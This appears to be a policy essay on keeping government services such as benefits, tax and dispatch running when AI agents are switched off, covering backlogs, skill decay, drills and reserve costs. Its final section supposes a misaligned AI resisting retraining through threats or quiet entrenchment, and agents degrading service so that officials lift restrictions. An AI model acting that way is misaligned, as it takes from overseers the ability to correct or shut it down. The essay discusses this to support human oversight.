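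The same law added a flat $600 a week for anyone entitled to at least $1 of unemployment benefit. CBS News reported that the money took 25 days to reach people, even though paying it required no new judgment about each recipient. A flat payment is quick to calculate but may still be slow to arrive unless somebody has set it up in the payment system beforehand.

The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *COVID-19* (2022) estimates that at least 6.2 million people waited a month or more for pandemic unemployment benefits. Delays to ordinary claims also persisted for years. According to the Department of Labor's *Building Resilience* (2025), 61.2% of first payments arrived within the normal two or three weeks in fiscal 2022 and 69.1% in 2023, against a standard of 87%.

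Florida paid Pandemic Unemployment Assistance (PUA) claimants a flat weekly amount until they proved they had earned enough to qualify for more. This is a sensible design for a reduced service, but the state then built up a major backlog of corrections. A state legislator told Bay News 9 (*GAO study states short changing unemployment recipients*, 2020) that when people asked for the right amount, their accounts could go on hold and even the flat payments stopped. An agency should keep paying the flat amount while it considers a request for more.

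### Speed, fraud and getting the money back

Paying unemployment benefits quickly led to large losses from fraud. GAO's *Unemployment Insurance* (2023) estimates that these came to between $100 billion and $135 billion, or 11–15% of all unemployment benefits paid from April 2020 to May 2023. The Department of Labor thought this estimate was probably too high. GAO defended its method but accepted that nobody will ever know the full amount.

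The inspector general looked at the first six months in California, Georgia, Kentucky and Michigan. An estimated 42.4% of the money in the programmes it tested was paid improperly, compared with 15.6% a year in the same states before the pandemic. Improper payments include those to people who may well have qualified but whose files lacked a document. Likely fraudsters received 13.8% of the money, up from 2.8%. These estimates come from 214 cases in states that the inspector general picked partly because they looked risky, so they are a poor guide to the whole country.

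Self-certification is one of four causes the inspector general lists for these problems. After Congress began to require proof of past work, 22 of another 40 PUA claims that the auditors examined were still improper. The auditors hand-picked those 40, so the share doesn't show how common improper claims were overall, but the new rule didn't help where states failed to apply it.

A simple check for duplicates might have done more. The auditors found 951 claims in 28 states connected with no more than 34 suspicious people in their sample. States blocked 495 of these claims and paid $7.1 million on the other 456. Comparing names, addresses and bank accounts across claims doesn't require AI. So when an agency has to drop some of its checks, it should probably drop detailed income checks and keep identity checks.

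States recovered little of the money they overpaid during the pandemic. The Department of Labor's *Pandemic Overpayments Established and Recovered by State* (2026) covers three temporary programmes that paid out about $661 billion. By April 2026 states had identified $62.6 billion in overpayments and recovered $5.5 billion, or 9%. They had given up their claim to another $13.7 billion that didn't involve fraud. For two of the programmes, states may deduct what someone owes from later benefits for only three years after the original payment, and that time has run out. A government should expect to recover little of the money it pays out wrongly during a switch-off.

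Britain made a similar trade-off on a smaller scale. When the number of people on Universal Credit rose from three million to six million, the Department for Work and Pensions suspended some of its controls so that it could pay them promptly. It also moved 6,000 of its 8,000 compliance staff to other work, according to Civil Service World's *NAO sounds alarm over DWP’s ‘record high’ fraud and error rates*. Overpayments rose from 9.4% to 14.5% of spending on the benefit in a year. The National Audit Office concluded in *Department for Work and Pensions Accounts 2020-21* (2021) that people in need had received prompt support, but that this had led to significantly more fraud and error.

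Checking afterwards was slow and incomplete. When DWP later applied three of the suspended checks to claims from that period, it found something wrong with 11% of them, an official told MPs. rightsnet (2021) adds that DWP had no plans to review another 433,000 of the riskier claims because they had already ended. The overpayment rate was still 12.4% in 2023–24 and fell to 9.7% the following year, according to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025). By then about 6,000 people were reviewing existing claims, as many as DWP had taken off compliance work in 2020. They had checked 1.15 million claims and saved an estimated £581 million, or roughly £500 a claim (National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*).

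Suppose the benefits agency pays 100,000 new claimants a flat $600 each on the basis of a signed statement, and 15% of them are fraudulent. The agency loses $9 million and recovers almost none of it. The other 85,000 people get their money weeks earlier, at a cost of about $106 each. The fast payments look worth that cost, given how quickly poor households run out of food.

A reduced service that pays claims without checking them would be much worse if fraud had no upper limit. In 2020 criminals needed some time and effort for each false claim, whereas AI agents can now file thousands. The agency should therefore pay only one claim per person and per bank account, and set a limit on total unchecked payments, beyond which no more go out until someone has reviewed the situation.

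### How long a backlog lasts

Suppose an office that receives 20,000 cases a day switches off its AI, and its staff can decide 6,000 a day by hand. The backlog grows by 14,000 a day and reaches 280,000 after 20 working days. A new system then starts with a capacity of 24,000 cases a day. New cases use 20,000 of that, leaving 4,000 a day for the backlog, which takes another 70 working days to clear. The disruption lasts 18 weeks in total, including the four weeks of manual work.

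The table improves one figure at a time by 10%.

| Change | Backlog after the stop | Working days to clear it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 280,000 | 70 |
| Staff decide 6,600 cases a day | 268,000 | 67 |
| The stop lasts 18 days | 252,000 | 63 |
| The new system decides 26,400 a day | 280,000 | 44 |
| Only 18,000 cases arrive a day | 240,000 | 40 |

The number of arrivals matters most, because it affects both how fast the backlog grows and how much capacity is left to clear it. If arrivals rise to 22,000 cases a day, perhaps because anxious people apply twice, clearing the backlog takes 160 working days. Doubling the manual staff would cut the time to clear the backlog from 70 days to 40, the same gain as 10% fewer arrivals.

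But the office reduces its backlog only if it eliminates cases, for example by cancelling a round of benefit reviews, rather than postponing them. If it postpones 2,000 cases a day during the stop and they all come in afterwards, it still has 280,000 to clear and still needs 70 days. The British licence extensions postponed cases in this way, so they made the wait easier for drivers but saved the agency little work.

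Manual capacity still matters a great deal for the people in the queue. If staff take cases strictly in order, the longest wait is about 14 working days. If no more than 6,000 of each day's cases are urgent and staff take those first, urgent applicants don't have to wait, but the longest wait for everyone else rises to 20 days. This assumes that staff can recognise urgent cases quickly, which is a good reason to put one or two questions about income and danger at the top of the form.

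A service with little spare capacity can take years to clear a backlog, as Britain's driving tests show. The agency that runs them estimates that the pandemic prevented 1.1 million tests, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into car driving test waiting times* (2025). In the three years from April 2022, it carried out 485,000 more tests than it would have at its earlier average, or about 160,000 extra a year. At that rate, clearing the missed tests would take almost seven years even if demand had stayed the same, but demand grew. The number of people passing the theory test, which comes first, rose by 43% in five years. In September 2025, about 760,000 tests from the backlog were still outstanding, and the agency now expects waiting times to return to normal in November 2027.

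The driving test agency had tried to expand. After 19 recruitment campaigns it had 83 more examiners than in early 2021, though it needed 400. It also asked all 220 qualified staff in other jobs to return to testing for six months, which produced about 145,000 additional tests but delayed their normal work. The shortage also increased demand, because learners booked before they were ready and resellers used automated programs to grab appointments, charging up to £500 for a £62 test. A benefits agency with a long queue should expect similar behaviour, with applicants using AI agents to queue for them.

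### Which reduced service suits which office

Different offices need different reduced services, and most of these services require a legal power that the agency may not have. The combinations below are suggestions. Experience from the pandemic supports them reasonably well for benefits and licensing, less well for tax, and hardly at all for dispatch.

| Service | Reduced service | Legal power needed in advance |
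|---|---|---|
| Benefits | Repeat payments to existing claimants and cancel reviews. Pay new ones a flat sum on a signed statement, with caseworkers for people in danger or without identity papers. | To pay without a fresh decision, accept a statement as enough evidence, and correct amounts later without penalising honest mistakes |
| Tax | Postpone returns and audits. Keep withholding going, and let the self-employed pay the same instalments as last year. | To move deadlines and waive penalties when the agency's own system is off |
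| Licensing | Extend existing licences, except where there is a known danger. Decide first-time applications by hand, starting with people who need the licence for work. | To extend licences as a group, and to suspend a dangerous holder at once |
| Emergency dispatch | Have qualified staff ask a few fixed questions and send the nearest free crew, with simple software or paper. | To let staff send crews without the system's approval, and to pass calls to neighbouring control rooms |

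American licensing law is fairly well prepared for a shutdown. Under the U.S. Code, a federal licence for a continuing activity doesn't expire while a properly filed renewal application is undecided. States can have the same rule, as Maine does in the Maine Revised Statutes' *Expiration*. The rule doesn't help people seeking a first licence, and unlike the British extension, it helps licence holders only if they apply in time. The office must therefore still be able to receive applications and prove when they arrived.

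Tax law is less well prepared for a shutdown. In 2020 the IRS postponed deadlines across the country, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Proposed Disaster Regulations* (2021). The U.S. Code's *Authority to postpone certain deadlines by reason of Federally declared disaster* (2021) lets the Treasury postpone deadlines by up to a year for taxpayers affected by a declared disaster, a significant fire, or a terrorist or military action. If the IRS switched off its own AI because it no longer trusted the system, the shutdown would probably not qualify. Ordinary extensions would give people more time to file but not to pay. Congress could fix this by adding the failure or deliberate shutdown of a tax system to the list of qualifying events.

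Postponing returns also delays refunds. The agency could keep paying small refunds that match the employer's record of wages and tax, and hold the rest.

Dispatchers can't postpone emergency calls, so a control room can handle more calls with the same staff only by spending less time on each one. If six people each need six minutes per call, they can handle 60 calls an hour. Four people can do the same if they cut each call to four minutes, for example by asking only where the caller is, what happened, and whether the person is awake and breathing. They will send some ambulances to people who don't need one, and crews will run short sooner. Neighbouring control rooms can take some of the calls, provided they don't depend on the same AI.

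All of these powers are open to abuse. A government could suspend reviews before an election or postpone taxes for its friends, and it might find a reduced service so convenient that it never restores the full one. The law should therefore specify who can start a reduced service, set an end date of a few months that only the legislature can extend, and require the agency to publish how many people are waiting. For benefits, the end date has to leave time to move people back to the full service gradually, so that the agency doesn't ask two million claimants for paperwork in the same month.

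## Keeping the fallback staffed, practised and believable

When the benefits agency introduces its AI agents, it could have a sound reduced service to fall back on and a law that permits it, but find ten years later that nobody can run that service. While the agents work well, nobody uses the fallback, so nobody notices it getting worse.

### How a fallback decays

Suppose 1,000 trained caseworkers, just enough to handle the caseload at the time, move to other jobs when the agents take over and agree to come back in an emergency. If a tenth of them drop out each year, 590 are left after five years and 349 after ten. If the number of cases grows by 5% a year, it is 63% higher after ten years. The fallback could then handle about 21% of the cases, even if the remaining staff had forgotten nothing.

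Forms and data go out of date too. A printed form may include questions about a benefit that no longer exists, the bank may have changed its file format, and many of the numbers on the emergency call list may belong to people who have left. Each problem is easy to fix in a quiet week, but an agency that never practises will probably discover them all at once, when it needs the fallback.

In the 1980s the US Army had a reserve like this, the Individual Ready Reserve, made up of former soldiers it could recall in a war. GAO's *Individual Ready Reserve* (1990) found that most of them received no mobilisation training in fiscal 1987 or 1988, and that the refresher training the Army did provide generally didn't match their intended wartime roles.

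### Bainbridge's "ironies"

The psychologist Bainbridge made the original argument about this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), writing mainly about industrial plants and partly about aircraft. Engineers automate a process because they consider human operators unreliable, but they leave people the tasks they can't work out how to automate, which are often the hardest. The operator's job becomes watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

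Bainbridge gives several reasons why people are bad at taking over from automation. Manual skills fade without use, so an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one after years of watching a screen. Knowledge fades too, because people recall best what they use often. An operator who takes over suddenly also doesn't know what the process has been doing. In manually controlled plants, operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. And a takeover usually happens because something has gone wrong, which is when the operator needs more skill than usual.

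Watching the system is no easier. Even a motivated person can't pay close attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. If the computer decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them.

Two of her points matter especially for AI administration. Early automated plants relied on operators who had learned the work by hand, and she warned that later generations wouldn't have those skills. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need "the greatest investment in human operator training", because people so rarely have to step in. An agency whose agents have run smoothly for eight years probably lacks staff who know what to do when they fail, unlike one whose agents fail every week.

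Her main remedy is to let operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift. If that is impossible, they need practice on a simulator, though it can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* revisited the argument three decades later and found that the technology had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

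Caseworkers at a benefits agency can spend a morning reading a file, so, unlike control room operators, they hardly need quick reactions. The fallback is more at risk if they lose their knowledge of the work or if no new caseworkers are trained to succeed them.

### How fast people forget

*Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) combines 457 reports on what happens to skills that people stop using. People lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about 6.5 months, and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months. If accuracy declines steadily, someone who practises every three months loses just under a quarter of the accuracy gain between sessions, and someone who practises once a year loses nearly all of it.

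These averages hide large differences. In *Microsurgical skill decay in novices one year after training*, beginners still had an estimated 68% of the reduction in errors they had gained from training after a year, although the true figure could be between 25% and 92%. *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia* reports that skill in emergency airway management and defibrillation declines four to six months after training, while skill in inserting dialysis catheters lasts at least a year.

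All of this concerns manual work. The dissertation behind the 2025 analysis, *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023), left out tasks in which people only speak or recall facts, which make up much of a caseworker's job. The best evidence on office work is probably *Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, which covers 35 studies of training relevant to workplaces. Skills decayed most in tasks with moderate mental demands and little physical effort, which seems to describe casework. But the study found no clear linear relationship between the length of the break and the amount of skill lost, so an agency can't use it to decide how often to retrain people.

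Most research on forgetting tests people who have just learned a skill. Someone who decided disability claims for 20 years will probably remember much more. Their difficulty may be that they clearly remember a rule that has since changed.

Regular practice prevents much of the loss of skill. *The effect of continuous at-home training of minimally invasive surgical skills* compared surgical trainees randomly assigned to keep practising at home or to stop. Right after training, both groups made a median of 1.3 errors in a suturing task. Six months later, the group that kept practising still made 1.3, while the other group made 3.8 and took over a minute and a half longer than before.

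### Doctors who worked with AI and then without it

People might also lose skill while still doing the job if AI does part of it for them. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI software in late 2021. All of the doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the software arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients. In the three months afterwards, on days when the software was off, they found at least one in 22.4%. This is a fall of six percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5.

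The main criticism is that other things changed at the same time. The number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, suggested that the heavier workload could explain the fall in detection rates. Budzyń and colleagues attribute most of the increase in colonoscopies to the suspension of Poland's national screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. They adjusted for patients' age and sex, but not for how busy the doctors were. The two centres with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest falls, which may be partly a return to normal after an unusually good period.

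In the same study, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients on days with AI, a lower share than before AI was introduced. The difference could be chance. But if the fall were entirely due to lost skill, one would expect the software to make up for more of it. The researchers took this figure as a sign that earlier trials exaggerated the benefits of AI by comparing it with doctors whom AI had already made worse. A change in patients or workload seems at least as likely. In a reply to letters about the study, three of the researchers described the study as hypothesis-generating.

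Later results are more reassuring. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors before, during and after their use of AI. The doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 29.7% of patients before they had AI and in 30.0% after it was removed. A three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues also found no decline in performance in colonoscopies done without AI, according to the commentary *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025). However, the study covered a single centre, and its team included developers of the software.

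Neither study is an exact replication. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once the AI is gone. That would help with a switch-off, which also removes the AI completely. But in the Norwegian study, the less experienced doctors were gaining experience throughout, which could have hidden a loss, and some of them did few examinations in the last phase. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study.

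So it is unclear whether AI assistance makes experienced doctors worse at working alone. This matters less for AI administration, because all these doctors kept doing colonoscopies, while a caseworker whose cases have gone to AI agents stops deciding claims altogether. Research on unused skills is a better guide to what happens to that caseworker's abilities.

In a letter about the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend that hospitals schedule periods of work with the AI off and measure performance with and without AI separately. Bainbridge suggested something similar, and the advice makes sense whether or not the Polish result holds up.

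### Ways of practising

The easiest form of practice is a tabletop exercise, like those the US Treasury held on the debt limit. It takes only an afternoon and is good for exposing disagreements about who decides, but it doesn't test whether the stored payment file opens.

US federal agencies also hold continuity exercises, such as the government-wide Eagle Horizon series, in which they practise moving essential functions to other places and people. A 2017 directive called for agencies to resume these functions within 12 hours and keep them going for 30 days. But the exercises usually simulate the loss of a building. Staff who move to another site normally use the same software there, so an agency could pass every year without learning whether it can work without its AI.

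Hospitals can practise working on paper for a few hours while their record systems undergo maintenance, often at night, when fewer patients arrive. This keeps the forms current and staff familiar with them, but it also teaches staff to expect short outages. In 2021, Ireland's maternity hospitals had planned only for short outages.

Pilots and reactor operators have to meet fixed standards for recent practice. US airline pilots must have made three take-offs and landings in the previous 90 days, and they regularly practise failures in a simulator. A licensed US reactor operator must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to keep the licence active. An operator who falls short has to work 40 hours under supervision before taking charge again. A benefits agency could use a similar rule to decide who counts as part of its reserve, instead of counting everyone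 who was once trained.

Every year Google deliberately breaks its own systems in a company-wide disaster test lasting several days, according to Communications of the ACM's *Weathering the Unexpected*. Business Insider reports that the ten engineers behind these tests give no warning. One test simulated an earthquake near the company's headquarters. Some engineers had arranged for their systems to fall back on office workstations, Network Computing reports, but nobody could reach the workstations once the simulated earthquake had also knocked out the log-in system. A tabletop exercise would probably have missed this, because the engineers believed their fallback worked.

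Google has also shut down a system on purpose to stop its staff from relying on it too much. Many of Google's programs use a service called Chubby to coordinate with each other. Chubby failed so rarely that engineers began to build programs that couldn't run without it, and when it did fail, those programs failed too. Google therefore set a target for how often Chubby should be available. If Chubby beat the target in a quarter, engineers took it down deliberately, which exposed new dependencies soon after they were created.

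An agency could do the same by switching off its licensing agents for one afternoon a quarter. It would soon hear from any office that had come to depend on them without telling anyone. Planned outages of public services affect people who never agreed to take part, so these outages should stay well within the tolerable interruption. That rules them out for emergency dispatch, where staff could instead handle some live calls on every shift without seeing the AI's suggestions, while the AI stays ready to take over.

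### Realistic drills and sham drills

| | Realistic drill | Sign of a sham |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | Real claims, drawn at random, including incomplete and disputed ones | Prepared examples with every document attached |
| Volume | All the cases in one region, with only the staff it would have in a real switch-off | A few dozen cases, or extra staff from other regions |
| Notice | Staff find out that morning | Managers pick the best people and print new forms the week before |
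| Length | At least two weeks | Everyone goes home before a payment is due |
| Help from AI | None, including search, summaries and translation | Staff check the agents' answer before they decide |
| Result | The right money reaches people's accounts, and outsiders check a sample | The report records that the drill took place |

Volume is the easiest part of a drill to get wrong. If one region practises while the others run normally, its managers can borrow staff and the drill will go well, but in a real switch-off every region would be short of people on the same day.

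The length of a drill matters because a backlog takes time to build up. Suppose a region receives 250 cases a day and its staff can decide 200 by hand. After one day 50 cases are waiting, and the region can dismiss this as a slow start. After ten working days 500 are waiting, new applicants wait two and a half days, and people have begun to call about their claims. Answering those calls takes up staff time, an effect that a one-day drill would not show.

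Many organisations settle for less. A database specialist writes in Voice of the DBA's *Expect the Unexpected with DiRT* (2019) that a few companies he worked for scheduled regular disaster tests, but often on systems nobody expected to take over real work. He calls this "arguably not a good test, but better than nothing". That is fair if the staff know how little they have tested, but such a test is worse than none if a minister later relies on the result.

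An unannounced drill with real claims could hurt claimants, so the agency should start with announced drills. An official who isn't taking part should be able to end any drill and bring the agents back if urgent payments are about to be late. The agency should record a drill ended this way as a failure, and it should publish all failures. A minister has more reason to trust a fallback that failed in March and passed in September after someone fixed the forms than one that has never failed, which has probably had easy drills.

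### What a standing reserve would cost

This example uses invented figures. Each month the agency receives 50,000 new claims and 50,000 changes of circumstances, and it reviews a twelfth of its two million existing claims. A caseworker can decide five claims or changes a day, or complete eight reviews. Doing everything by hand would take about 2,000 caseworkers and 400 supervisors. At $100,000 each per year, including overheads, they would cost $240 million a year, which is roughly what the agency saves by using AI, before subtracting the cost of the AI.

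One permanent office handles 5% of cases without AI, with 100 caseworkers and 20 supervisors. In a switch-off, the agency cancels reviews, so it needs 1,000 caseworkers instead of 2,000. The office supplies 100, and the other 900 come from a reserve of former caseworkers who now work in other jobs. If only three in four turn up, the reserve needs 1,200 members. Each member works ten days a year in the permanent office, in short blocks every quarter, and receives a small retainer.

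| Item | Calculation | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent office without AI | 120 people at $100,000 | $12.0 million |
| Practice days for the reserve | 1,200 people, 10 days each, $455 a day | $5.5 million |
| Retainers | 1,200 people at $2,000 | $2.4 million |
| Drills, forms, stored lists and separate equipment | Assumed | $3.0 million |
| Total | | $22.9 million |

This is just under a tenth of the $240 million, or about $11 per claimant. Requiring 28 days of practice a year, as much as a reactor operator gets, would add almost $10 million.

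These costs would rise over time because the agency has to replace former caseworkers who leave the reserve. If a tenth of the 1,200 leave each year, the agency needs 120 newly trained people annually. An office of 100 caseworkers who each stay for two years produces only 50 a year, so after five years the reserve would be down to about 900. To keep the numbers steady, the office would need about 210 caseworkers and would handle roughly 10% of all cases, with a reserve of about 1,050. The total cost would then be about $35 million a year. An agency that budgets only for the people it already has will run into Bainbridge's problem of the next generation within a few years.

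### Whether a government could afford it

The case against such a reserve is serious. A government would pay every year for something it may never use, and a finance ministry looking for savings will notice. If one six-month switch-off happens every 20 years, the agency spends $458 million on the cheaper version between switch-offs. Existing claimants would get most of their money anyway from the stored payment file, so the reserve mainly helps the 300,000 people who start to qualify during those six months. It costs about $1,500 for each of them, which is not good value when the benefit is $600 a month.

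Handling a share of cases without AI also becomes harder to defend as AI improves. If the agents are faster and more accurate, claimants whose cases go to the permanent office get a worse service for the sake of everyone else. If AI-written applications increase the number of cases tenfold, handling 5% of them without AI would take 1,000 caseworkers instead of 100.

Some of these objections have good answers. The agency can fix the number of staff instead of the percentage, if its reduced service limits how many claims each person can make. It can also reduce the unfairness by choosing cases at random and letting the agents check each caseworker's decision afterwards. If the two disagree, a second caseworker reviews the case.

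The permanent office is also useful when nothing has gone wrong, because it shows how people would have decided similar cases. Suppose it receives 250 disability claims a month, chosen at random, and refuses 25% of them, while the agents refuse 40% of the rest. A gap that large would almost never arise by chance. Somebody would investigate after a month, even though the gap wouldn't prove that the agents are wrong. In the imagined agency, this comparison might have exposed the wrongful refusals long before the auditors did. Preventing one such failure may save more than the reserve costs.

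The calculation also leaves out the value of weakening the continuity barrier. That value could be far greater than the value of paying people on time, but it depends on how likely a dangerous fault is, which nobody has reliably estimated.

Some services don't need reserve staff. Tax audits can wait for months, and a government can extend most licences by order, so it could let this work stop during a shutdown and spend the money on reserves for benefits and emergency dispatch. A reserve for benefits looks affordable at 10–15% of the savings from AI. Reservists would arrive too late to take over dispatch, so a government probably has to keep paying for most of its dispatchers or accept that it can't safely switch the AI off at short notice.

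## Deciding to switch off when the services themselves are leverage

A practised fallback makes a switch-off less harmful, but a minister still has to order it, and others may want to prevent that, such as the supplier of the benefits agency's AI agents, which would lose a large contract. An AI system that pays benefits to two million people gives leverage to whoever controls it, because so many people would suffer if it stopped.

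### Passive and active leverage

*Passive leverage* involves no threat or demand. The minister leaves the agents running because people are waiting for Monday's payment. With *active leverage*, someone threatens to withhold the service unless the government gives them what they want.

A supplier could threaten to withdraw its model unless the ministry renewed the contract at twice the price. An administrator with the only working credentials could demand money. A misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its operators didn't intend, could also make a threat. It might offer to keep paying claimants as long as nobody retrained it.

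A good fallback weakens both kinds of leverage, but it needs more protection against active leverage. Somebody who wants a stop to cause harm can time it for the day before payments are due, or delete the stored payment file first. The supplier, the administrator and the agents should therefore have no access to the fallback.

Threats are also risky for whoever makes them. A minister who is unsure whether a system is dangerous will be much surer after the system, or its owner, has threatened to leave disabled people without money. A capable misaligned AI would probably see this and make no threats, since it could protect itself just as well by being useful and taking on more work as the last caseworkers retired. Passive leverage is therefore probably the greater worry with AI, and it is harder to recognise because an honest system would create the same dependence.

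### The air traffic controllers' strike of 1981

American air traffic controllers tried active leverage when they went on strike in August 1981. Their union, PATCO, wanted a $10,000 annual raise for every controller, a 32-hour week and full pensions after 20 years. Butterworth, Schultz and Schultz, in *More Than a Labor Dispute*, report an estimated cost of $770 million for these demands and $40 million for an early government offer. Airlines were then running about 14,000 flights a day, and the strikers expected the government to give in once those flights stopped.

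On 3 August, most of the country's 17,272 controllers walked out. *Air Traffic Control System*, a report by the NTSB, which investigates accidents for the federal government, puts the number of strikers at about 11,400. The FAA, which runs air traffic control, estimates about 12,300, according to Airways.

The strike was illegal, and President Reagan gave the controllers 48 hours to return. ABA Journal's *August 5, 1981* quotes his reason: government "has to provide without interruption the protective services which are government's reason for being". Reagan used this argument to refuse the strikers, though people usually use it to argue for keeping essential workers happy. Officials expected at least half of the strikers to return. Only 1,260 had returned by the end of the week, according to Time's *Turbulence in the Tower*. Reagan fired 11,345 others.

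He could do this because the FAA had a plan. The FAA had published it in November 1980, under the previous administration, according to Dollars & Sense's *The Economics of the Air Controllers' Strike*. About 3,000 supervisors took over the radar screens, along with 2,000 controllers who hadn't gone on strike and 900 from the military. AIN (2006) reports that the FAA closed many small control towers and moved their staff to busier places. The FAA also made airlines cancel about half of their peak-hour flights at 22 major airports.

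So roughly a third of the usual staff kept most of the flights going. The investigators estimated that the system could handle 75% to 83% of the airlines' pre-strike schedules. This was much better than some managers had expected. In June, Tampa's airport had planned to replace 65 controllers with 15 supervisors and handle 45–50% of commercial flights, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Planning a trip?*.

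The union's president had warned that flying would be unsafe during a strike, partly because some supervisors hadn't worked at a radar screen for years. The investigators interviewed about 220 controllers and supervisors at 45 sites that August and September and concluded that the FAA had not compromised any basic procedure. But the replacements were working up to 60 hours a week, which is hard to keep up.

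The strike was expensive even though it failed. Time's *The Skies Grow Friendlier* reported that airlines were losing nearly $30 million a day in August. At that rate, their losses would have passed the estimated cost of the union's demands in 26 days. The government should have paid if these were the only costs, but Butterworth and colleagues point out that other federal employees would have asked for similar terms. A government that gives in to one threat can also expect more threats.

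The lasting harm was the loss of skilled staff. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1986) reports that the number of fully qualified controllers fell from 13,200 to about 3,400. The FAA had predicted that rebuilding would take two years, but after four years it had only about 9,300. Only about half the recruits passed training. The Flight Safety Foundation, an independent group that had assessed the system soon after the strike, told GAO that it was less safe than before the strike. GAO recommended restricting air traffic until there were enough qualified controllers, although most of the controllers and supervisors it surveyed still rated overall safety as adequate or better.

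The FAA had a reduced service running within days of the strike, but took more than a decade to rebuild the full one. In September 1990 it still had about 2,400 fewer fully qualified controllers than before the strike. A year later its total controller workforce was 4% below target, according to GAO's *FAA Staffing* (1991).

The FAA's plan let the government carry out its threat to fire the strikers, but it didn't deter the strike. One striker said afterwards, "I thought Reagan was bluffing." A government's fallback will discourage threats only if the people who might make them believe that it works and that ministers would use it. Publishing the results of realistic drills would help show that it works, since a supplier that had watched one region manage without its AI for two weeks would know it had little leverage.

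The strike is only partly encouraging for someone planning an AI switch-off. The government had nearly 6,000 people who already knew the work and months of warning to prepare. It could also reduce demand by cancelling flights, whereas a benefits agency has no similar way to reduce the number of claimants. A country whose AI had directed aircraft for 20 years would have few supervisors able to take over.

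### Controllers who stayed at home in 2019 and 2025

In January 2019, far fewer air traffic controllers had much more influence. Controllers had been working unpaid for over a month during a government shutdown when a small number at a few key sites called in sick. The absences disrupted flights up and down the East Coast, which arguably helped to end the shutdown later that day, according to OPB's *Air traffic controllers warn of ‘tipping point’* (2025).

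The same thing happened more slowly in 2025, when controllers went unpaid from 3 October to 12 November. An airline representative told senators that the share of flight delays caused by controller shortages rose from 5% to 16% over the first four weeks, according to AAAE's *Hearing Report* (2025). Shortages rose sharply after Halloween. On 7 November the FAA ordered airlines to begin cutting flights at 40 busy airports, and the cuts were due to reach 10%. The disruption peaked two days later, with nearly 3,000 cancellations and 11,000 delays in one day, Fortune (2025) reports.

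That same day, eight Senate Democrats voted to advance a deal to reopen the government. The Air Current describes the strain on air travel as central to ending the shutdown, along with expiring food aid and other programmes. The timing fits this account, but several pressures were growing at once, so nobody can say how much the controllers contributed.

Controllers started returning to work almost as soon as a deal looked likely. The number of sites reporting too few staff fell from 81 on 8 November to four on 12 November, according to the Department of Transportation's *U.S. Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy & FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford Freeze* (2025). The FAA held the cuts at 6%, then reduced them to 3% and ended them on 17 November, according to its *Cancellation of Emergency Order* (2025).

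A few absences in 2019 achieved more than 12,000 strikers had in 1981 because politicians could bring the controllers back just by ending a shutdown that most politicians wanted to end anyway. The absent controllers were short of money or exhausted, and some had taken second jobs, but they weren't asking for more money or shorter hours. There was also no organised strike to break. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said in November 2025 that he didn't plan to fire controllers who stayed away (Ortutay, 2025, *Transportation secretary says he doesn’t plan to fire air traffic controllers*).

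He could hardly have replaced them. The Washington Examiner's *Senators warn of ‘fragile’ US air system after 43-day shutdown* reports that officials told senators the system was 25% short of controllers and trainees were resigning from the FAA's academy in unprecedented numbers. With so little spare capacity, a few people can have great leverage without making a threat or even agreeing on what they want. AI systems could have the same leverage. If an agency's AI agents became unreliable whenever officials restricted them, the officials might lift the restrictions, whether or not the agents had intended this.

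### Minimum-service laws

Many countries try to limit the leverage of essential workers without banning strikes altogether. They require a minimum service during a strike, such as emergency surgery or trains at commuting times. An Italian law of 1990 requires unions in essential services to give at least ten days' notice of a strike and to agree the minimum service with employers in advance. An independent commission checks that the minimum is adequate.

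Britain passed a harsher law in 2023 that let employers in some services name individual workers who had to work during a strike. Employers apparently never used it, and Parliament repealed it in December 2025. An employer that has to work with the same people afterwards may not want to force them, so a minimum level of service that both sides have agreed on is probably more useful.

A government could write similar terms into its contract with an AI supplier. The supplier might have to give a year's notice before withdrawing, keep a defined minimum service running in the meantime, and hand over the records in a readable form. A company with assets and other customers has good reason to honour such a contract. But the terms don't help if the government distrusts the AI itself, because that AI would be providing the minimum service. The agency's own fallback would then have to provide it.

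### Bank resolution plans

Large banks had passive leverage in the 2008 financial crisis. Governments rescued several of them because a collapse would have interrupted payments and lending for everyone else, so bankers didn't need to threaten anybody. Bankers who expected a rescue also had less reason to be careful.

Governments responded by making banks prepare for their own failure. Since 2010, US law has required the largest banks to write *resolution plans*, often called living wills, that explain how they could go out of business without disrupting the financial system. A plan identifies the functions that others depend on, such as processing payments, and explains how the staff, software and supply contracts behind them would stay available while the rest of the bank failed. Regulators can reject a plan, and in 2016 they found the plans of five large American banks not credible and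 required the banks to fix them.

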